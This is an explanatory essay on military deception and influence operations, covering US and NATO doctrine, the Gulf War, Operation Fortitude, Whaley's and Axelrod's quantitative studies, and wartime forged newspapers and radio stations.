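# Influence operations and deception in military information warfare, from classic tactics to AI-generated media

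## What do armies mean by deception and influence operations?

Military deception and influence operations are two ways that armed forces, governments and armed groups use information to achieve their goals. Military deception misleads an adversary's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes, feels or does. It can be open or covert, and its content can be true or false. Both practices are old, and both work through sources that people already trust, such as a reconnaissance photograph, an agent's report or the evening news. Software that generates convincing text, pictures, voices and video has made some of those sources much easier to imitate.

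The Gulf War of 1990–91 provides an example of each. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and a US-led coalition was preparing to drive its army out. Nearly 17,000 US Marines waited aboard ships in the Gulf, after conspicuous exercises off the Saudi coast that suggested a landing from the sea. The Marines themselves expected to land, but the coalition attacked overland instead. According to a US Navy account reprinted in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), the threat of a landing tied down at least seven Iraqi divisions, though this estimate comes from the side that carried out the deception.

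The American public had meanwhile heard a different message. In October 1990 a fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti, who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them to die. In 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. A public relations firm had arranged her appearance on behalf of a group funded mostly by the Kuwaiti government. Human rights investigators found no reliable evidence for the killings.

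The ships were meant to deceive a handful of generals, and the deception succeeded if those generals left their divisions in the wrong place. Nayirah's story was meant to build support for a war among millions of people who had no troops to command.

### How the United States and NATO define them

Armed forces define their terms in doctrine, the official guidance that officers learn and plan by. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined military deception in 2012 (a newer edition of the doctrine dates from 2017) as actions that deliberately mislead the decision makers of an enemy army, paramilitary force or violent extremist organisation, causing the enemy to do or not do specific things that help the mission. The person misled must have the authority to make the decision the deceiver wants. Enemy spies and sensors are normally only a way to get false information to that person. If a general believes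 the false account but does not respond as the planner intended, the deception has failed.

American practice is a little wider than the American definition. In "deception in support of operations security", planners plant many false signs for foreign intelligence services to collect, so that the true signs become harder to read, but they do not target a particular commander.

Psychological operations, or PSYOP, are planned messages to foreign audiences. The current American wording comes from the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed on 2 December 2025. It says that such operations convey "selected information and indicators" to influence the emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately the behaviour, of foreign governments, organisations,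 groups and individuals. The Pentagon had dropped the name in 2010 in favour of "military information support operations" (MISO), which it thought more accurate and free of sinister associations. Hegseth restored the old name on the grounds that it suits the branding of the work, ends confusion and helps to "revive the warrior ethos".

The renaming changed only the label. The memorandum makes the two terms interchangeable where older statutes use MISO. Its definition hardly differs from the one that Steven Aftergood (2010) quoted from the Pentagon's doctrine of that year, or from the entry for MISO in the U.S. Space Force's *Operations in the Information Environment* (2025), published less than five months before the renaming. In American documents from the years between, the same activity appears as MISO.

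NATO's definition of deception is close to the American one but looser. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020) defines it as deliberate measures to mislead "targeted decision-makers" into behaving in a way that serves the commander's objectives. An earlier NATO definition specified the enemy as the target, listed the means (manipulation, distortion or falsification of evidence) and required a reaction that harmed the enemy's own interests. The 2020 text drops all of this. Without the list of means, showing a genuine object at the right moment counts as deception just as showing a forged one does. A footnote adds that the decision-maker may be "a person or artificial intelligence", whereas the American manual of 2012 refers only to "key individuals". Britain withdrew the 2020 NATO publication (AJP-3.10.2) on 1 April 2026 as no longer current, but the definition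 remains almost word for word in the glossary of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023).

That glossary also defines psychological operations as planned activities that use communication "and other means" to influence the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of "approved audiences". The American definition has "foreign" instead of "approved". Neither definition requires the message to be false.

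"Influence operation" is a broader term than PSYOP because it also covers campaigns by intelligence agencies, ministries, political movements and hired firms. Journalists often use "information operations" to mean the same thing, but NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) uses it for a staff function, in which officers at a headquarters analyse, plan, assess and integrate activities that affect what people think. "Cognitive warfare" is a newer and vaguer term. A NATO concept of 2025, quoted in Small Wars Journal, defines it as "the fight for cognitive superiority".

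### What they are not

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread by someone who knows it is false or misleading. The same content is usually called misinformation when people spread it in good faith, so an invented story can start as disinformation and become misinformation when people who believe it share it. Both terms describe content and the state of mind of whoever spreads it, while deception and influence operations are activities that may or may not use disinformation.

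Propaganda is harder to define because its official meaning has changed. American doctrine once used the word neutrally for any communication that supported national objectives by influencing opinion. As Aftergood noted, the Pentagon adopted a negative definition in 2010. NATO's current definition covers information that promotes a political cause or point of view, "especially of a biased or misleading nature". Historians mostly still use the word neutrally.

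Public affairs is the military's press office work. NATO requires it to be accurate and truthful and gives it no part in planning or carrying out deception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise want commanders to keep deception out of what they release to the public, since they would otherwise lose the public's trust. Truthful news can still help a deception, because enemy intelligence officers read newspapers, and the Joint Chiefs' manual lists published sources among the ways to reach a deception's target. An accurate news report about Marines rehearsing a landing would have helped the 1991 deception even if press officers had said nothing false.

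An army practises operations security by identifying which facts about itself, and which visible signs of those facts, an enemy must not obtain, and then protecting them. Deception shows the enemy something misleading, and it depends on operations security to hide signs of the truth. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the Pentagon had added the term "competing observable" to its dictionary for any sign that contradicts the deception story, the false account that the target is meant to piece together. In 1991 the most damaging competing observable would have been a sighting of coalition armour massing in the desert far to the west of Kuwait. NATO nevertheless requires the two processes to stay separate, partly because merging them could weaken the legal and policy limits that apply only to deception.

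Cyber operations are actions in or through computer networks. An intruder who shuts down a power station or steals a file does not need to make anyone believe anything. If the intruder plants a false story on a newspaper's website, the intrusion is the means of delivering the deception. A network can also be part of the deception itself. According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology*, the US Marine Corps's updated deception doctrine includes fake networks that obscure the size of a force.

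### Target, content and source

Most operations can be classified by whose decision or belief they are meant to change, whether their content is true, and whether the audience knows who is speaking.

Military deception ordinarily targets a decision maker and influence operations a mass audience, but the line between them is blurring. In *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare*, Major George Wasickanin (2026) describes a new course for the Army's PSYOP specialists, which graduated its first 44 students in April 2026. The old course concentrated on messages to large populations, such as campaigns to discourage insurgent recruitment. Students now practise disrupting an enemy commander's decisions in a simulated large war. Messages also pass from one kind of target to the other. Several US senators repeated Nayirah's story before the Senate voted 52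 to 47 to authorise the Gulf War. A sensible way to classify an operation is by the decision its planners set out to change, whoever else hears the message.

Deception and influence operations can both use true content as well as false. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, British Defence Intelligence began to publish daily assessments from declassified material. The British edition of NATO's 2023 doctrine describes their purpose as highlighting Russian failures and, where appropriate, Ukrainian successes. Assessments chosen for that purpose are attempts to influence even when they are accurate.

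A true statement can also deceive. Suppose a coalition spokesman, trying to keep Iraqi troops on the coast, had announced in February 1991 that thousands of Marines stood ready off Kuwait. The statement would have been true but still military deception, because the American and NATO definitions are both based on misleading someone and neither mentions lying. Egypt did something similar with whole formations in 1973. According to NATO's account, Egyptian forces repeatedly mobilised, practised river crossings and stood down, until Israel had mostly stopped reacting. On 6 October they crossed the Suez Canal as they had practised. The troops and exercises were real, but the Israelis drew the wrong conclusion from them.

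Propaganda is traditionally labelled by colour, according to how it presents its source. White propaganda names its real sponsor, as the British assessments do. Grey propaganda leaves the source unstated or unclear. Black propaganda claims to come from somebody else, often from the enemy's own side. DefenseScoop describes a clandestine American military campaign, begun in 2020 and uncovered by Reuters in 2024, that used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines. The accounts posed as Filipinos, which makes the campaign black. Nayirah's testimony falls between grey and black, since a real witness spoke in person but the organisers hid who her family was and most of the funding behind her.

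The related term "covert" has a narrower meaning in military use than in everyday speech. A 1987 Joint Chiefs glossary, reproduced in Psywarrior's *Glossary Department of Defense Military and Associated Terms*, uses it for operations that conceal the sponsor's identity, while "clandestine" operations conceal the operation itself. Influence campaigns usually have to be visible to work, so those that rely on secrecy hide the sponsor.

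The colours white, grey and black describe only the source of a message, not whether it is true. A government can lie in its own name, and a black radio station may broadcast accurate news for months to build an audience for one falsehood.

A forged video clearly labelled as satire shows why the three questions need separate answers. Suppose a defence ministry releases, under its own name, such a video of an enemy president fleeing in a bathrobe, made with AI. The events are invented, the source is white, and the ministry does not intend anyone to believe the clip is real. It is therefore neither deception nor disinformation, though it may well be part of an influence operation, since ridicule can wear down an enemy's morale. If someone then removes the label and reposts the clip as leaked footage, that person is spreading disinformation. Classifying a video therefore also requires knowing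 who showed it to whom, and what they presented it as.

### Channels, trust and synthetic media

A channel is any route by which information reaches the target, such as a spy, a radar, a newspaper, a social media feed or a chatbot. American doctrine calls it a conduit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that deceivers seldom address the target directly. A deceiver usually puts something where an intelligence collector will find it and counts on the collector's organisation to pass it upwards. Every person or system along the way can delay the message, drop it or change its meaning, so a planner needs to know the whole path and, ideally, have a way to learn what reached the target.

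The deceiver exploits the target's trust in the channel, because the target usually has no other way to judge a report. A general in Baghdad could not go and look at the ships, so he had to weigh each report largely by where it came from. A false report is more believable when it comes through a source with a good record. Deceivers can exploit the target's trust in its own people just as well. One technique in NATO's list is the deliberate leak, which lets the other side believe that its skilful intelligence work has won a vital secret. Exploiting trust can also destroy it. Doubt about its own intelligence systems may paralyse an enemy, which suits the deceiver, but the rules on public affairs exist to prevent the same doubt about newspapers or official statements at home.

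Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works mainly on text. It splits a passage into short pieces, calculates how likely each possible next piece is, adds one and repeats the process. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Such a model can write a press release, a soldier's letter home or a thousand differently worded comments in many languages, and readers cannot tell from the fluency of the text whether it is true. Many image and video generators start with random noise and gradually refine it into a picture that fits a written description. Voice-cloning software imitates a particular speaker from recordings.

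Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that depicts a real person or place in an event that did not happen, such as a cloned voice of a real general giving an order he never gave. The word combines "deep learning", the technique used to make deepfakes, with "fake". An AI-generated image of a soldier who never existed is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it doesn't depict a real person. Genuine footage of an older war with a new caption is neither, but it can be just as misleading.

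## How does a military deception work?

Planners of a military deception start with what they want the enemy commander to do. They then work out what he would have to believe to do it, and finally what he would have to see or hear to believe it. The 2017 edition of American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, lists these steps as "see, think, do", the order in which the target goes through them.

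British planners in East Africa learned in 1941 that planning a deception has to start with the action they want the enemy to take. General Archibald Wavell meant to attack Italian-held Abyssinia from the north, and he wanted the Italians to expect him in the south so that they would move troops there. The Italians believed the deception, but Wavell's staff had not worked out how they would respond. They pulled back from the south and strengthened the north, where he was about to attack. The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a 1988 manual on battlefield deception, lists the episode among deceptions with unwanted side effects.

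### From the action back to the evidence

The most famous deception of the Second World War protected the Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944. The Germans knew that the Allies would invade France, but not where. The shortest crossing from England led to the Pas de Calais, the coast around Calais, well to the north-east of the Normandy beaches. The southern half of the Allied deception plan, Fortitude, was meant to make the Germans expect a landing at the Pas de Calais, and the northern half was meant to make them expect one in Norway. Fortitude was part of Bodyguard, a wider plan to disguise Allied strategy across Europe.

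The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the goal of a deception from its objective. The goal is the advantage the deceiver's side will gain, and the objective is what the enemy must do, or fail to do, to provide it. In their example, the goal is decisive superiority along the main line of attack, and the objective is for the enemy to keep his armoured reserve where it cannot interfere for the first 36 hours. Fortitude's goal in the south was to let the Allies build up enough strength in Normandy before the Germans could drive them back into the sea. Its objective was for the German divisions near Calais to stay there before the landing and for as long as possible after it.

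A German commander would leave a strong army idle during the Normandy invasion only if he believed it was a diversion and expected a bigger invasion at the Pas de Calais. To support that belief, the Allies used the deception story that a large army group under General George Patton was waiting in south-east England. The Joint Chiefs want a deception story to read like the enemy's own intelligence estimate, because that is what the planner hopes the enemy will write.

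The Allies began supplying evidence only after that. Signallers sent the radio traffic of headquarters and divisions that did not exist, workmen built dummy landing craft, and German spies whom the British had caught and turned reported troop movements. But much of what the Germans could observe was true. Patton was a real general, Britain was full of soldiers, and they were about to invade France. The Joint Chiefs recommend using far more true signs than false ones, because the enemy can check the true ones.

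The Allies could not simply have hidden the invasion. In *Stratagem*, a study of surprise attacks and deceptions between 1914 and 1968, Whaley (1969) found that some more or less specific warning had reached the victim every time. Large operations involve too many people and too much visible activity to stay secret. A deception story gives the enemy another explanation for the signs that secrecy fails to hide, such as the ships gathering in English harbours.

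### Through the channel and back

A sign has no effect unless the enemy picks it up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a sign an indicator, and an observable once it reaches a channel the enemy is watching. A dummy landing craft that no German aircraft photographs is only an indicator.

When a German operator intercepts a radio message from an imaginary division in Kent, direction-finding equipment locates the transmitter and an analyst decides what sort of unit would send such a message. An intelligence staff compares the result with agents' reports and adds a division to its list of Allied forces. A summary of that list reaches the generals and eventually Hitler. The Joint Chiefs call the analyst and the staff "filters", because they combine, condense or slant the information they pass on. A planner has to estimate how long each filter will take, since even a perfect forgery is useless if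 it arrives after the decision. Filters can also help the deceiver, because a staff officer who matches a radio fix with a spy's report thinks he has found confirmation, even though both came from the same planners in London.

Jones's lemma holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but that, within limits, the deceiver's chances improve with each additional channel he controls. It is named after R. V. Jones, the British physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry during the Second World War. Suppose each channel outside the deceiver's control has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing the truth. A deception then survives one such channel 80 per cent of the time, but five only 33 per cent of the time. In 1944 the British controlled the German spy network in Britain, and Allied fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft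 away, so the Germans had few independent ways to check what they were told.

The planner also needs feedback on whether the deception is working. The Joint Chiefs divide this feedback according to the same three verbs. For "see", the planner asks whether his side put out the planned sign and whether the enemy picked it up. For "think", he asks what the enemy concluded, and for "do", whether that conclusion is leading to the wanted action. The Allies had exceptional feedback from Ultra, the intelligence they obtained by reading German ciphers. They learned from it before the landing that Hitler expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais.

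Ultra decrypts misled the British about Norway. The northern half of Fortitude was meant to keep German troops there by threatening an invasion, and the decrypts showed no large movement out of the country up to D-Day, so London concluded that the deception was working. According to the US Army, this was completely wrong, because Hitler kept his troops in Norway regardless of the deception, thinking of it as his "zone of destiny". Figures collected by Whaley fit that explanation. Germany had 16 divisions in Norway and Denmark in January 1944, 17 in April and 18 on D-Day, but it already had 13 there in June 1941, long before Fortitude.

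The planners were wrong to treat the German divisions' staying in Norway as evidence that Hitler believed in the threat there. Suppose they had begun by putting the chance that he believed in it at 50 per cent. His divisions would almost certainly have stayed either way, so seeing them stay should have left the estimate at 50 per cent. A decrypted German assessment that forecast a landing in Norway would have been better evidence, because the Germans were less likely to write one if they did not expect a landing.

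The same difficulty affects Fortitude South, the better-known half of the operation. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers already thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing site, so some of the divisions near Calais would probably have waited there without the deception. Fortitude's contribution is most plausible after 6 June, when the Germans still expected a landing at Calais despite news of the huge one in Normandy.

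### Using what the target already believes

Whaley and three co-authors collected practical rules for deception in *Deception Maxims*, a paper that the CIA sponsored in 1980. The US Army based its own ten maxims largely on theirs. Some rest on case histories and others on psychology or game theory, and the Army admits that several are common sense that nobody has formally tested.

Fortitude is the standard example of Magruder's principle, that it is easier to keep a target in a belief he already holds than to persuade him of a new one. The principle is named after the Confederate general John Magruder, who in 1862 made a small force at Yorktown look large to an opponent already inclined to think himself outnumbered. People tend to see what they expect, so they need less proof to accept a report that confirms their beliefs than one that surprises them. Planners must therefore find out what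 the enemy thinks before they can choose what to tell him. His beliefs can even influence the real plan. By landing in Normandy, the Allies could exploit the German belief that the invasion would come at Calais.

A deceiver can sometimes use repetition to create a useful expectation that the target does not already hold. In early 1942 three large German warships were at Brest, on the French Atlantic coast, and had to pass through the English Channel to get home. Sudden jamming of the British radars would have given the escape away, so General Wolfgang Martini's signals service jammed them at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. The ships sailed through the Channel on 12 February. The tactic exploited people's tendency to miss a series of small changes, even when the total change is large.

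The Royal Air Force did something similar before it bombed the German rocket research station at Peenemünde on 17 August 1943. Small groups of fast Mosquito bombers had repeatedly flown the same route to Berlin. On the night of the raid, eight more Mosquitos flew that route, and 203 German fighters went to defend the city. The British sent 597 bombers to Peenemünde and lost 40. According to a German account written after the war, the fighters might otherwise have shot down another 160, though that number is a guess.

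False alarms make a defender less alert even when nobody plans them. In Whaley's collection, 17 surprise attacks came after false alarms. In at least five of these cases, warnings had been correct when the source sent them, but the attacker then postponed the operation. Several excellent spies, including Richard Sorge in Tokyo, lost credibility this way just before they sent their warning of the actual attack. About 44 per cent of the operations with a planned date started late.

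Under the sequencing rule, planners leave the signs most likely to reveal the real plan until the last possible moment, so that an enemy who sees through the story has little time to move his troops. The invasion fleet had to leave port eventually, but even if the Germans had spotted it on the evening of 5 June, they could not have moved an army from Calais to Normandy by morning.

Planted documents need particular care because an intelligence officer who finds the enemy's plans is likely to suspect a trick. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft carrying officers with secret plans for the invasion of Belgium and the Netherlands made a forced landing in Belgium, and the officers failed to burn the papers. According to the US Army, the Belgians thought the papers were planted because they believed no real army could be so careless. In 1942 the British in Egypt printed a false map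 of ground conditions that made a bad route towards the Alam el Halfa ridge look easy, and left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans took that route. Such plants succeed partly because a target who has to capture, decode or piece together evidence tends to trust it, but if this is too difficult, the target may never notice the message.

*Deception Maxims* counted ten incidents of leaked plans, five genuine and five false. The recipients dismissed four of the genuine plans and believed all five false ones. These figures probably exaggerate how often officers misjudge leaked plans, because historians tend to remember the blunders. They rarely write about an officer who believes a genuine plan or throws away a clumsy forgery. The incidents prove that both mistakes happen, but not how often.

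The side effects of a deception are hard to foresee. British propagandists once had to persuade the Germans that an attack was imminent without prompting resistance groups to rise up, fight and die in support of an invasion that was not coming. They worded their broadcast so that the Germans might read something into it but the resistance would have no grounds to act. A deceiver can also fool his own side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to identify and isolate the information a deception generates so that their own commander does not use it in planning.

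### Doubt or false certainty

Fortitude's southern half tried to make the Germans sure of something false. Other deceptions aim only to make the enemy less sure of what is true. The US Army calls the first approach M-deception, for misdirection, and the second A-deception, for ambiguity. A game from *Deception Maxims* shows the difference.

Ambiguity deception makes the defender consider more possible targets, and it can work without anyone believing anything false about where the attack will come. Suppose an attacker can strike either of two places, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender has no idea which to choose, the attacker finds his target undefended half the time. If the attacker makes a third place look equally threatened, the defender chooses correctly only one time in three, and the attacker's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With n equally believable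 places, the chance is 1 − 1/n.

Each additional place threatened helps the attacker less. In the game, a fourth place adds about eight percentage points to the attacker's chance and a fifth adds five. Whaley estimated that going from three options to nine would at least triple the planning, the signals and the dummy equipment, while in the game it raises the attacker's chance from 67 to 89 per cent. The extra threats must also be believable together. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, Allied planners dropped simulated threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa. The Germans would have found so many threats hard to believe, and Sicily would have stood out as almost the only place that did not seem threatened.

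The game also assumes that the defender can hold only one place. A defender with enough troops can guard every place, though this takes more troops than he would need if he knew where the attack would come. In most wars he doesn't have enough, so when he is unsure, he either spreads his troops out and is weaker everywhere or waits for better information.

In a misdirection deception, the attacker persuades the defender to guard one place and strikes another. If there are only two possible targets and the deception succeeds completely, the attacker has a 100 per cent chance of striking the unguarded one. Whaley wrote that the ultimate goal of stratagem is to leave the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", and American doctrine has used versions of the phrase ever since. The deception can fail if the defender misses the false evidence or disbelieves it. A defender who rejects the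 false target when there are only two can infer the real one.

Whaley's remedy was to combine the two methods by adding a spare alternative. Suppose the defender accepts the false story six times in ten. With two places, the attacker succeeds 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 67 per cent he would get from ambiguity alone with three places. If he adds a third believable place, a defender who rejects the false story still has to guess between the other two. The attacker then succeeds in the 60 per cent of cases where the defender accepts the story and in half of the remaining 40 per cent, for a total of 80 per cent.

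Bodyguard combined them across Europe. Threats to Norway and the Balkans gave the Germans several places to worry about, while in France the evidence pointed to the Pas de Calais. Whaley described the Normandy deceptions as nested, with separate plans to protect the overall strategy, the Channel crossing and the tactics of the landing. Even if the Germans had worked out that the Allies would invade France that summer, they would still have had to work out where the Allies would land.

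### When to spend a deception

Many deceptions use up the asset they depend on. A double agent who has sent reliable reports for years can tell one major lie, but the enemy may never trust him again. If his controllers wait too long, the enemy may unmask him first. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated double agents, broken codes and secret weapons as versions of this problem. He recommended deciding in advance how much must be at stake, then using the asset on the first occasion that meets that threshold.

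He illustrated it with a dice game. The following rules reproduce all his published results. A player throws a die and can either stop and win twice the number shown, in dollars, or pay the number shown and throw again in the hope of a higher one. Each throw stands for an event of varying importance, stopping stands for using the asset, and the payment stands for the loss from going through an event without using it.

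| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Stop on any throw | $7.00 |
| Stop on 2 or more | $7.80 |
| Stop on 3 or more | $8.25 |
| Stop on 4 or more | $8.00 |
| Stop on 5 or more | $6.00 |
| Stop only on 6 | −$3.00 |

A player who stops on 3 or more wins $9 on average. Before stopping, he rejects an average of half a throw, at an average cost of $1.50 per rejected throw, so he loses 75 cents and keeps $8.25. A player who holds out for a 6 wins $12 but first rejects an average of five throws at about $3 each, for a net loss of $3. Waiting for a better throw raises the average return up to a point, but holding out for the best one is the worst policy in the table.

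The dice game leaves out the chance of losing the asset. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adds it in a later version of the model. The paper is about secret ways into computer systems, but it makes the comparison with double agents itself. In this version, an asset's persistence is the chance that it will still be usable next year if its owner leaves it alone, and its stealth is the chance that it will still be usable if he uses it.

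Suppose that a double agent gets one opportunity a year, with stakes equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. He has a persistence of 80 per cent and a stealth of 40 per cent, and his controllers value a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain now. Under a threshold of 3, they use him in two years out of three, for an average gain of 4.5. His total value V is what he brings this year plus what he is worth if he survives:

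V = 2/3 × (4.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 × V) + 1/3 × (0.9 × 0.8 × V)

This simplifies to V = 3 + 0.48V, so V is about 5.77. Using him every year gives 5.47, and saving him for a 6 gives only 2.94.

How high the stakes should be before a double agent lies depends on the risk of exposure and on how often important events occur. An agent whom the enemy will probably catch within the year should lie at once, even for small stakes. It is better to wait longer if the agent is safe while idle but certain to be exposed once used. Waiting also makes more sense when the stakes are occasionally overwhelming, as they were in the invasion of France. The British had let their double agents build credibility through years of mostly accurate reports, and they used up much of it in 1944.

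But planners can misjudge the probabilities. The British long hesitated to use "Window", strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes, because they feared the Germans would copy it. It worked very well when they did use it, and radar operators still had to deal with it decades later. The US Army concludes that people often exaggerate the risk of using up an asset, and adds that spymasters have kept trusting double agents despite strong evidence against them. In the model, greater stealth lowers the best threshold, so both examples support using assets earlier. Axelrod also concluded that the target's leaders may feel most confident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes are high, even though they have mostly seen how he behaves when he has reason to hold back.

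### How often does deception succeed?

Whaley made the first serious attempt to count how often deception is followed by surprise. His main tables cover 67 large operations between 1914 and 1967. In 49 of them the attacker used deception and achieved surprise, in 11 he achieved surprise without deception, and in seven he tried deception but did not achieve surprise. Surprise followed deception in 49 of 56 cases, or 88 per cent. Whaley concluded that the deceiver almost always succeeds, however skilled the victim is at deception.

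When attackers achieved surprise, the enemy also suffered an average of 14.5 casualties for each of theirs, compared with 1.7 without surprise. Mass surrenders account for much of this difference. With the most extreme tenth of cases removed, the ratios fall to 5.3 and 1.1, which is still a large advantage. Better generals and stronger armies may have been more likely both to achieve surprise and to win with few losses, so surprise may explain only part of the advantage.

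Whaley's method of finding cases favours his conclusion. He included an operation in the main tables only if it involved surprise or deception, and his sources had already labelled only six cases as deception. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. A deception that fooled nobody produced no surprise, so he had no prompt to look for it. He did collect 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception for comparison, but he chose that number himself, and it affects the result. When these are counted with his smaller tactical cases, surprise occurred in 30 of 83 operations without deception, or 36 per cent. If he had collected 106 comparison operations instead of 53, the figure would have been 22 per cent.

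*Deception Maxims* enlarged the collection to 232 engagements between 1914 and 1973 and used it to test Magruder's principle. Surprise followed in 106 of the 110 deceptions that played on the enemy's preconceptions (96 per cent) and in 17 of the 21 that did not (81 per cent). If preconceptions made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, by a standard exact test. But the result depends on very few failures. If two of the four failed deceptions in the smaller group belonged in the larger one, the rates would be 95 and 89 per cent. Someone also had to judge what each enemy commander had believed beforehand, and did so decades later and knowing the outcome, when it is easy to find a preconception behind a deception that worked.

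The overall success rate, 123 out of 131 or 94 per cent, is even less reliable. The smaller, tactical engagements in the collection are a convenience sample, made up of cases the researchers could readily find. The researchers also left out deceptions that never led to a battle, which they acknowledged probably inflates the success rate. If forty failures were missing, including them would lower the rate to 72 per cent.

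Even a single deception can be hard to classify as a success or a failure. In 1941 Germany hid its preparations to attack the Soviet Union by pretending that it still planned to invade England. The US Army counts two of the operations involved, Shark and Harpoon, among its examples of failure, partly because only five landing barges and ten fishing boats were available to carry the supposed assault force. Whaley marvelled at how readily the British accepted the threat for more than a year after Hitler had given up the idea. Both may be right, since the British could have feared an invasion without paying any attention to the barges, a possibility that a table with one column for success cannot record.

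The Army's manual added its own error when it reported the effect of false alarms. It cites a June 1981 version of the paper for the finding that deceptions combined with false alarms achieved surprise 92 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for deceptions without them. The table in the 1980 paper does not support this comparison, and the manual's next paragraph contradicts it, reporting that surprise followed in all 23 cases that combined the two.

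If 123 of 131 deceptions achieved surprise, including all 23 that involved false alarms, then 100 of the other 108 succeeded without them, or 93 per cent. The advantage is therefore about seven percentage points, not the 25 given in the manual. Even if false alarms made no difference, 23 successes in a row would happen by chance about one time in five.

The figures of 92 and 67 per cent may come from comparing all engagements with and without false alarms, whether or not anyone attempted deception. In Whaley's 1969 table, which makes that kind of comparison, 17 of 20 operations that followed false alarms achieved surprise (85 per cent), compared with 85 of 143 other operations (59 per cent). This is reasonable evidence that defenders stop heeding warnings after several false alarms, but it does not show that a planner who already has a good deception story gains much by adding false alarms.

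## How were trusted media exploited before generative AI?

In 1944 the Allies deceived the German army largely through its own spies and radio interceptors. Other deceivers have worked through newspapers, broadcasters and conversations between ordinary people. Some forged a trusted outlet or took over a real one. Others passed a story through intermediaries until its origin was lost, or posed as members of the audience they wanted to influence. Soviet and Chinese military thinkers also developed broader theories of how to steer an opponent with information.

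### Forging a trusted outlet

In September 1916 Captain Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, wanted the Germans to fear a landing on the Belgian coast. His biographer, Admiral William James, wrote that Hall had a fake edition of the Daily Mail printed, with a short report of flat-bottomed boats and great military preparations on England's east coast. The report was missing from the ordinary edition, as if the censor had caught it too late. Copies of the fake went to the neutral Netherlands, where German intelligence read the British press. The Germans trusted the report because it seemed to be a genuine newspaper's mistake.

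The Germans sent troops to the Belgian coast, but British officers who knew nothing of Hall's forgery heard about the movement and feared an imminent invasion of England. The idea was already familiar to them. The Daily Mail itself had warned of the German threat for years, and Bingham, in *The Daily Mail and the First World War*, notes that a series of its articles from 1909 sold some 1.6 million copies as a pamphlet. The story comes from the British side, decades later, so it is weak evidence of how many troops the Germans moved or why.

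In the Second World War, the British set up fake radio stations. Sefton Delmer, a former newspaper correspondent in Berlin, ran them for the Political Warfare Executive, which was responsible for propaganda to enemy countries. His first, Gustav Siegfried Eins, began broadcasting in May 1941. Its speaker, "the Chief", sounded like a patriotic old soldier who was loyal to Hitler but furious with corrupt Nazi officials. Germans who would have dismissed these accusations from the BBC could take them more seriously from him. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Gestapo searched Germany for his transmitter, while Peter Seckelmann, who played him, spoke from a studio in the English village of Aspley Guise.

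Delmer aimed two later stations, Atlantiksender and Soldatensender Calais, at German troops. Smithsonian Magazine describes them as designed to be indistinguishable from official Nazi radio, but with better dance music. Most of the news was true, but the stations slightly exaggerated the speed of Allied advances and the number of German casualties. Delmer told his staff, "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt", where "cover" meant the honest material that kept people listening.

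Many German soldiers listened to Soldatensender Calais, but they can't all have thought it was a German station. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, wrote in his diary in November 1943 that it evidently came from England and that its propaganda was very clever. Soldiers who guessed this might still have tuned in for the music, and believed the news because so much of it proved correct. Delmer, who ran the campaign, described it in a 1962 memoir, but official evidence stayed secret for 50 years after the war, so for a long time the campaign's reputation depended heavily on his account.

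Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, imitated the general style of an international news agency rather than a particular outlet. Its Amaq agency issued short, dry bulletins credited to an unnamed "source", while the group's official statements celebrated the same attacks in religious language. Amaq was aimed partly at foreign journalists, who quoted it because it was often first with accurate news of the group's attacks. They generally knew that Islamic State ran Amaq, but trusted it because of its record. Islamic State then damaged that record by claiming attacks that were not its own. In June 2017 it claimed an attack on a Manila casino that the police blamed on an indebted gambler, and in October it claimed the Las Vegas mass shooting, in which the FBI found no link to the group.

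### Seizing the channel

In the last weeks of the Second World War, the British also broke into real German broadcasts. German transmitters went silent during air raids so that bombers could not navigate by them. The British then took over the empty frequency with a powerful transmitter called Aspidistra. They relayed the German programme from another station so that listeners noticed no break, and inserted false announcements. One told civilians to travel to zones supposedly safe from bombing. German radio warned listeners that the enemy was giving counterfeit instructions on German frequencies. The British broadcast similar warnings themselves, which made it harder to know which announcements to obey.

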